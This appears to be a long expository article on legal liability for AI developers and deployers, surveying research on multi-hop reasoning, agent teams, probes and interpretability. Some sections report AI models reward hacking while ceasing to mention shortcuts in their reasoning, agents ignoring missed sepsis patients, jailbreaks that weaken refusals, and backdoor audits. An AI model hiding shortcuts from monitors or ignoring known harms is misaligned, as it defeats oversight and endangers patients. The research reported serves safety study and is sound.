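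That can't be the right way to use the word, because carmakers are just as certain that some of their customers will die on the road, and nobody accuses them of knowingly killing people. Recklessness fits better because it depends on whether the risk was justified. A developer that found the 2% failure rate and could have reduced it cheaply, but didn't and never told its customers, would be consciously disregarding a risk. A prosecutor would not need to show that the developer had heard of any particular patient.

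Defamation law is less willing to accept general knowledge in place of specific knowledge, as the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* shows. The two approaches are compatible if the duties differ. A developer who knows the model's failure rate has a reason to repair it or warn customers, but would need information about a particular order to stop it.

Invented citations in legal filings also involve knowledge about a type of failure. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such inventions can follow predictably from a model's design and the text it receives, and are therefore a foreseeable engineering risk. For now, the main legal consequence falls on the lawyer who signs the document. Courts have no settled doctrine for holding the maker of a faulty legal research tool liable, although one may develop, according to the paper.

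### Private traffic and public weights

Developers often can't see what their customers are doing, though everything so far assumes they can. Some contracts forbid the developer to store a customer's inputs or let its staff read them. A customer may also run the model in its own cloud account, where the developer sees nothing. The table assumes that the hospital builds and instructs its own agents in every case.

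| How the hospital runs the model | Who can test it for a general weakness? | Who can inspect the activations for this order? |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, which keep records | Both, though the hospital can test only its outputs | The developer, at the time or by running the saved input again |
| On the developer's servers, which keep no records | Both, in the same way | The developer, only at the time and only if the contract allows it |
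| In a cloud account that hides the weights from the hospital | Both, in the same way | Neither, though the cloud company might be able to |
| On the hospital's own machines, with public weights | Anyone with a copy, inside and out | The hospital |

Privacy terms and outside hosting can prevent the developer from seeing a particular order, but the developer can still test the model on invented patients. These restrictions are therefore a good defense against the claim that the developer should have known about this patient, but a weak one against the claim that it should have known the model misses interactions. A contract may also allow software to scan the traffic while forbidding people to read it. A monitor could then alert the hospital directly without anyone at the developer learning who the patient is.

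Models with public weights show why access alone doesn't justify imputing knowledge. Anyone can download, test and inspect such a model. If being able to find a weakness amounted to knowing about it, every student with a copy would know about it. Any doctor could have read the articles about asbestos, but Judge Wisdom placed the duty to keep up with them on the manufacturers, because they sold the product to people who would breathe it in. Access determines what a person could find out, but some further fact, such as selling the model or using it on patients, has to explain why they should have tried.

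A developer that publishes its model's weights also gives up control. It can test the model before release and publish a warning afterwards, but it can't repair the copies on other people's machines. A hospital that downloads a copy has a stronger reason to read that copy's activations, since nobody else can read them.

### Who should answer for what

A court could treat each company as knowing what it could readily have found out, if the company could also have acted on the information and owed someone a duty to make the effort. In the hospital example, the developer can inspect and change the model, and the hospital knows the patient and can stop the order. The result depends on how the information was distributed.

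In the stored version, the two drug records reach the developer as separate requests among millions. The developer has little reason to connect them, and the hospital chose to keep the two agents apart, so the hospital is mainly responsible. In the combined version, the model receives both records but doesn't report the interaction. A simple test could have revealed that tendency, and a developer that sells its model for use with prescriptions should have run one. The hospital should have run one too, and it could have told the agent to report interactions. In the flagged version, whichever company ran the monitor is mainly responsible for the unread score.

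Mukherjee and Chang would divide responsibility with a graph. Each company, user and AI agent is a point, and arrows show who influenced what. A court marks each arrow as heavy, moderate or light, according to how much that influence mattered to the harm. One internal email about a risk might justify "moderate", while a series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify "heavy". The labels record a judge's or jury's opinion rather than a measurement, but drawing the arrows separately stops one company from blaming another as if only one of them could be at fault.

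Courts have ruled in older cases on when a well-informed customer relieves a supplier of its duty to warn. Judge Wisdom held that a middleman's presence does not by itself relieve a manufacturer of that duty, though the manufacturer is generally not liable if the middleman learns of the danger and deliberately passes the product on without a warning. In a later case about a worker at a Monsanto plant, the First Circuit ruled for the plant's suppliers because Monsanto was a "sophisticated user" of their products.

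A hospital is a sophisticated user of warfarin, but it may know very little about how a language model behaves when it receives a chart and an order together. The sophisticated-user defence should therefore cover the pharmacology but not the model's tendency to leave a danger unmentioned. *Acting with AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for professionals who take advice from an AI system. The developer should give them what they need to question the advice, including confidence scores, sources, and a warning where the training data is thin. A doctor who receives all that and doesn't check is at fault. But if the danger appears only in the model's activations, the doctor can't see anything to question.

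Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are narrower than they sound. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that misses drug interactions, harming one patient at a time, would fall well below that threshold.

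The EU's AI Act comes closer. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to one person's health. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also require identifying "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and allowing effective human oversight, but those rules do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither the California statute nor the European one expressly requires developers to read their models' activations.

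Device law, unlike imputation, can move the information to the company that needs it. Under the federal statute *21 USC 360i*, a hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell the government within 10 working days, and must also tell the manufacturer if its identity is known. If the assistant counted as a device and the patient died, the developer would learn about a case it could never have found in its own records, and could check whether the model had failed other patients in the same way.

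## Does an AI system put its scattered information together?

When a court adds up what a company's employees know, it may attribute to the company a conclusion that none of them drew. This is easier to defend if the employees would normally have drawn that conclusion. Researchers can test directly whether an AI system draws such conclusions. They have scattered related facts across a model's training data and tested whether the model can combine them, and they have given each agent in a team part of the evidence and observed whether the team pools it.

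### A city identified by its distances

Developers sometimes remove dangerous information from a model's training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could work out a missing fact from hints left in other documents. As a harmless test, they trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements about where "City 50337" lay relative to known cities, such as its distance from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but the model was not told this. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, so the model could not just name a nearby one.

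The researchers then asked the model what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model had to answer without written reasoning and without the statements in its input. It still did better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or defined a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. The models failed to learn some functions, and the researchers called the ability unreliable. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two.

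In this experiment, training itself combined the evidence. No document identified the city, but the trained model could, so a court that said the model contained this fact would not be adding its own inference. However, the evidence included thousands of statements that all pointed to the same answer. A danger hidden in a company's records is more likely to follow from two different facts that each appear only a few times.

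### Two facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested that harder case in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, facts about fictional people. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

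All four models correctly answered whom Russ had married and where Hay was born. They also did well on the combined question of where Russ's spouse was born if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 examples of the combined question answered for other couples.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, so it has to identify the spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up the birthplace. The researchers tried forcing the facts into layers in that order and, separately, training the model to identify the spouse partway through the layers, but neither method worked.

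The failure was narrower than it first appeared. The models answered some of the combined questions immediately if both facts had been in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and who created that language. They got about 20% of these questions right. Since they knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, they combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where they could have.

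A language model may be able to recall even a single fact in only one direction. Because of this known weakness, called the "reversal curse", Balesni and colleagues had to put the two facts in logical order within a document. A model that has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay may be unable to say whose spouse Hay is. Yet logicians who define distributed knowledge treat these as the same fact, because both versions rule out the same possibilities.

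### Why the second step fails

Experiments on small models suggest what goes wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. In the example of Russ, its lower layers would identify Hay correctly. But for facts that had appeared in training only on their own, its upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, not to start from a person and look something up. The model succeeded when the second fact had already been the second step of another question in training.

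Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar pattern with 100,000 invented people. With ordinary training, their models answered more than 90% of questions about single facts correctly. When the researchers added training texts that combined facts about some of the people, the models scored up to 78% on new two-step questions about those people, but never more than 2% on two-step questions about the others. The models had at most 774 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence of what causes the problem than of how common it is in commercial systems.

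Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help a small model either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three stated that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last was a question. Guessing would score 33%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens (word fragments) of background text.

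One possible remedy is to pass the data through the same layers twice, so that the second pass can look up the second fact. Zhang and colleagues found that this "looped" design solved the problem in their experiments. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, however, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a looped model the way language models normally learn, by predicting every token of a text. It answered almost none of the two-step questions whose linking person or thing had never appeared in a two-step example.

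### What the strongest models do now

The largest commercial models have improved a lot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on facts they had already learned. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, and every model was close to chance on four-step questions.

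Greenblatt got the better scores by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more computation but no useful information. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score fell from 60% to 46%.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do more. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts to compare it with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that neither used written reasoning. In one set of questions, the model had to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question harder by describing the city less and less directly.

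| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps when some facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, but the difference is too large to be luck. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design helps.

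A broader measure supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates questions by how long they take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answering without writing out its reasoning, got half of the three-minute questions right. The question length at which frontier models get half right had doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that this length is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly every question in the test set.

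How often models combine facts successfully still depends on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose answers a model might have learned as a direct association. The best models they tested combined the facts 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

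Written reasoning makes it much easier for a model to combine facts, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. *Omanic* (2026) tested models on 967 four-step questions and found that written reasoning helped less when the model lacked some of the facts it needed. Models also made more mistakes at later steps because earlier errors carried over.

For a court, these results mean that the model's age and type matter. It is reasonable to expect a strong 2026 model to be able to combine two well-known facts it has, and a developer could hardly describe them as unrelated entries in a file. That expectation is much less safe for facts the model learned from a company's own documents. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions organisations that keep training a model on internal documents to help their staff. Suppose a hospital did this, and one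 memo said Ward 6 uses a certain infusion pump while another said the pump sometimes delivers a double dose. The model might recite both memos and still fail to say immediately which ward was in danger.

The improvement also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A model that has to write out its steps leaves a record that a lawyer can read later. If a model can make the connection without writing out the steps, it may have done so even when its written reasoning never mentions bleeding.

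### Agents that each hold one clue

Agents in a team have to share their facts before any of them can combine those facts. Psychologists have studied the same difficulty in human groups since the 1980s, using a design called the hidden profile. Everyone in a group receives the same set of facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each person also gets a clue that the others lack, and the clues together point to the right answer. Nobody knows that the others have different information.

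*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts favour two towns, one across a bridge and one through a tunnel, over a school on a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked it. Anyone with all four clues would choose the school.

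Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best team, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%, compared with about 98% for the same model when it had all the facts. Models that reasoned better on their own did not reliably do better in a team.

People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while people with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. A review of earlier human studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone already had than facts only one member had.

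To find the step that failed, Li and colleagues then made every agent state all its facts in the first round on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could easily draw the conclusion once they had the facts, but they had not been sharing them.

Asking agents to share their information was less effective than forcing them to. In a test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams scored 46.7% when the prompt told them to share all their information. This was about twice their usual score, but a single agent given all the information scored 73.3%. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem, and larger groups did worse. Telling one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

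A simple procedure worked better. Each agent had to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then summarise the best evidence before voting. This raised scores on the 18 tasks to between 73% and 80% for the three models tested. The procedure did not tell the agents that their information differed.

Teams fail more often on HiddenBench than they would in ordinary work. The shared facts are deliberately misleading, and GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, which the researchers kept only if agents with partial information usually got them wrong. The models also date from 2025. But the comparison between withheld and disclosed facts is still sound, because the tasks were the same in both conditions.

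This is the closest experimental counterpart to the two bank tellers who each paid out $5,500. On the permissive reading, the evacuation team knows that it should choose the hill, because that follows from its members' combined information. But most teams chose something else, so saying they knew credits them with an inference they usually failed to make. Judge Tatel makes the same objection to piecing together innocent scraps of knowledge. The results fit Diamantis's test based on effort and obviousness better. The conclusion took little effort once the facts were in one place, and a few lines of instructions were enough to bring most of the facts together.

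### Nine agents and a sepsis program

A team can also fail when no information is hidden from anyone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

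Meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching patients who would otherwise die.

In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager divided it into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent. All nine could open the shared files and run the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

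The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do each of these. Agents tended to work only on the part they had been given. Some noticed the missing patients but ignored the problem, explained it away or left it for another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

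Averaged over the five models, single agents beat teams by 24 points. The gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of it. This doesn't prove that they caused the gap, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but did not control which agents ran tests. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

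The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average by 32 points, to slightly above the single agents' level. Making one agent responsible for safety added 26 points on its own, and the document alone added 15. A group chat helped some models, and having agents review each other's work was unreliable.

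The study covers only Claude models and artificial tasks, but an earlier paper, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found the same general pattern across 12 tasks.

The sepsis teams need a different legal analysis from the evacuation teams. If an agent saw that patients were being missed and did nothing, a court that accepted agents as knowers would not need to combine information from different agents. If no agent ran the program, the team did not hold the number of missed patients in parts that someone could combine. The program and the patient records largely determined the number, so the permissive reading could still treat the team as knowing it, but somebody had to run a test to find out. That is constructive knowledge, which depends on whether the company should have made sure that somebody ran one.

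### The hand-over in the hospital

In the stored version of the hospital example, nothing passed between the two agents, so the system did not combine the facts. Better models would not have helped, because the second agent could not have deduced the contents of a chart it never received.

In the combined version, the second agent has both drugs in its prompt. Medical texts discuss them together, so the agent needs to recall only one well-known fact, which is far easier than answering the questions about Belgrade's airport. If a doctor asked whether the combination was safe, a strong 2026 model would probably give the right answer.

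In nearly all the experiments on single models, though, researchers asked the model the question directly. Nobody asked the hospital's agent, which had instructions to process an order. The sepsis experiment suggests that an agent with a narrow job may not check for a danger outside that job, even when it could. Somebody would have to examine the agent's activations to find out whether it made the connection while confirming the order.

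A real system would often fall between these versions. Suppose the chart has 200 entries, and the first agent sends the second a summary of ten. If warfarin is one of the ten, the case becomes the combined version; otherwise it stays at the stored stage, even though the agents were in contact. HiddenBench suggests that agents are bad at working out which of their facts the others lack, so the hospital should not leave the first agent to choose what to include. It could require every summary to list all the patient's drugs.

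Failure to pool information is now a documented weakness of agent teams, and the remedies take a few lines of instructions. This weakens the hospital's defence that the facts were innocently separate. A hospital that divides a dangerous task among agents and tests none of the hand-overs may well be negligent, and its managers may be reckless if they had read the research and went ahead anyway. But the separate facts still don't amount to knowledge, because in neither case did anyone know about this patient.

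The patient's lawyers could use the same method to find out what went wrong. They could run the assistant a thousand times on her records, first with the original summary and then with warfarin added to it. If the warning appeared only when the summary listed warfarin, the hand-over would be the cause. If the agent confirmed the order with both summaries, they could ask it directly whether the two drugs were safe together. A correct answer would mean that the model contained the relevant pharmacology, but that the assistant's instructions, or the model's tendency to keep to its assigned task, had prevented it from using that information.

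## How reliably can anyone read a model's internal information?

The hospital agent's activations would hold the best evidence of whether it detected the danger while confirming the order. A court that treats a developer as knowing what an inspection would have revealed needs some idea of how well such inspections work.

### What a probe measures

A probe usually reads one layer of the model. For each order, the activations at that layer form a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

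score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

During training, software adjusts *w* and *b* until the dangerous orders score high and the safe ones score low, while the model doesn't change. The engineer then has to test the probe on new orders, because a probe with thousands of weights, trained on perhaps 2,000 labelled examples, could memorise the answers.

If the probe does well on new orders, the activations contain information that separates dangerous orders from safe ones, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use that information, because its activations carry many details about the chart and the order that are irrelevant to the answer, probably including whether the doctor typed in capital letters.

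The probe may also have learned to detect something other than danger. If most of the dangerous orders in the training data were for elderly patients, it might be detecting age, and would then do badly in a children's hospital.

Researchers often measure probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that distinguish right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. Changing the medical specialty lowered AUROC by about 0.03, and rewording the questions as clinical notes or casual speech lowered it by about 0.10. Performance fell unevenly on questions from other exams, and the study concludes that such probes are not yet a standalone safety check. A developer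 whose probe worked in the laboratory would still have to test it on the hospital's own orders.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers alter the activations at one layer during a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. They can add or subtract a pattern, which they call steering, or copy in activations from a different input, which they call patching. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from the change.

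In the combined version of the hospital example, an engineer could ask the second agent whether the order is safe and remove the pattern for dangerous interactions while it answers. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the later layers were relying on that pattern. The engineer should also try a random change of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model's answers.

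Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones, because a model can hold the same information in several places and its later layers may make up for a change in one of them. Successfully adding a pattern shows only that the model can respond to it. To find out whether the model was relying on the pattern in a particular run, the engineer has to remove it.

### Answers a model recognises but never gives

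In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much factual information a probe can find in a model beyond what its outputs reveal. They put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for facts that are hard to guess, such as who someone married or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and another language model marked them right or wrong.

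They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

*K* = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Suppose a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers. If a scoring method scores the correct answer higher in five of the six possible pairs, *K* is 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues first calculated *K* from the model's visible behaviour, using the probability that it would produce each answer or would call the answer true. They then calculated it from a probe trained on other questions. The probe scored higher on all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

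For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe could not supply that answer itself, so the researchers had to add it to the list. A lawyer could use such a probe to argue that a model encoded a little-known drug interaction, but only after somebody had discovered the interaction by other means.

A developer could partly get round this by scoring every possibility. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, few enough for software to score, but even a small error rate would produce thousands of false alarms.

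### Harmful requests that a model accepts

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues investigated whether the internal pattern that marks a request as harmful also produces the refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the short formatting text that software adds after it.

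When the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting text, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second result could also mean the model had misjudged how harmful those requests were, so they tried an intervention. They calculated one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal, each from the difference between two groups' averages. They found that the two directions were almost unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would score 1). Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone.

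The researchers then asked the model whether a request for help making a cake could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which here meant the request was harmless. The harmfulness direction therefore affects what the model says about harm, while the refusal direction mostly just produces refusals. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families.

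This is good evidence that something like the combined version of the hospital example can happen. A model can contain a pattern that marks a danger and affects its answer when somebody asks about the danger, yet do something else when nobody asks.

Reading the harmfulness pattern also gives developers a practical way to detect requests that their models wrongly accept. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) weaken the refusal pattern but leave much of the harmfulness pattern in place. On one model, Qwen2, a monitor based on the harmfulness pattern correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen prompts, correctly classified 17.8%.

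### Medical dangers missing from the answer

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a problem close to the hospital's in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). A probe on its activations ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

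Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they get that figure by subtracting one kind of measure from another. The 45% is the share of hazards that the model's answers flagged, while AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above safe ones, not how many hazards it would catch at a given rate of false alarms. The 45% is also too low, because the researchers' software searched the answers for keywords and missed some warnings that were worded differently. A better search raised the figure to 73%.

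The probe's score also needs care, because it may partly reflect writing style. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of them with hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 contained hazards. If you pair every hazardous case with every harmless one, about two-thirds of the pairs match a hazardous case written by the physician with a harmless real message. A probe could get those pairs right by style alone.

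Style can't explain the whole result, because the probe's AUROC on pairs of physician-written cases would be about 0.93 even if it made all its mistakes there. But if it made them all on pairs of real messages, its AUROC on those could be as low as about 0.7. A hospital's monitor would have to read real messages, and 12 hazards are too few to establish how well the probe works on them.

The researchers also tried to get the model to act on the information. Their most successful method pushed its activations towards their average for hazards it had detected. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a low setting, it did no better than pushing them in a random direction. Another method adjusted 20 patterns associated with hazards and changed none of the outputs.

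These results make it hard to blame a developer for failing to repair a model just because a probe could read the relevant information in it, but they are less of an excuse for failing to warn anyone. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, which would work even if the model itself didn't use the information.

Other experiments suggest that how reliably danger can be read from a model's activations depends on the kind of danger. In *CG-Probes* (2026), a probe for medical urgency missed fewer emergencies than a language model doing the same screening, and the probes handled about 30 times as many queries in the same time. The same approach failed to detect whether a topic was sensitive. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), which studied models that answer from retrieved documents, predicted danger from a small model's activations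 with at most 64.5% accuracy. It describes its evidence as correlational and calls for interventions to test its explanation.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains information that its final answer omits, and a reader can notice this without a probe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of them, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out.

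### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, and it can be very informative. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking, earning credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing it properly. The monitor detected this much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

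Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

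In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning was still worthwhile. But a mention is stronger evidence than the lack of one. If the hospital's logs contain the words "bleeding risk", the model almost certainly processed the danger. A lawyer who didn't find those words would want to know how the developer trained the model before concluding anything.

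### Reading single neurons

An engineer looking for dangers that nobody has thought of can't rely on probes, and would have to interpret the model's own parts. The smallest parts are neurons, each of which computes one number. Researchers say a neuron fires when its number is far from zero.

Until recently, most researchers thought that reading neurons one at a time was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break the activations down into simpler patterns.

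*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the pessimism was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. On that count, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata admits that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job.

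Two other teams support the general picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to the output and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to do two jobs if you consider only what makes it fire, but one if you consider what it adds to the output.

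Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons fire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). AI agents wrote the descriptions. Using only those, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made a neuron fire. This is an easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. Distinguishing a dangerous prescription from a safe one that uses nearly the same words would be harder.

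Understanding each neuron is also far from enough to understand what the model did with one patient's order. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons are generally related to the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. At the largest model's rate, a chart and order of 1,000 tokens would involve about 286 million neuron readings.

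No pharmacist or engineer could go through a model's neurons by hand. A developer would need software to read them and report anything alarming, and would then have to find out how often that software was right.

### Searching for behaviour that somebody planted

Auditing exercises test whether an auditor can find a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. Researchers train the behaviour into the model themselves, so they can check the auditor's answer.

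Shone and Dunlap studied models of this kind in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Some had backdoors, meaning behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original, and report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Neurons generally beat keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a developer that already knows which danger it wants to detect should probably still train a probe.

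They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them. A developer that has used such a method can't assume the information is gone just because the model no longer gives it.

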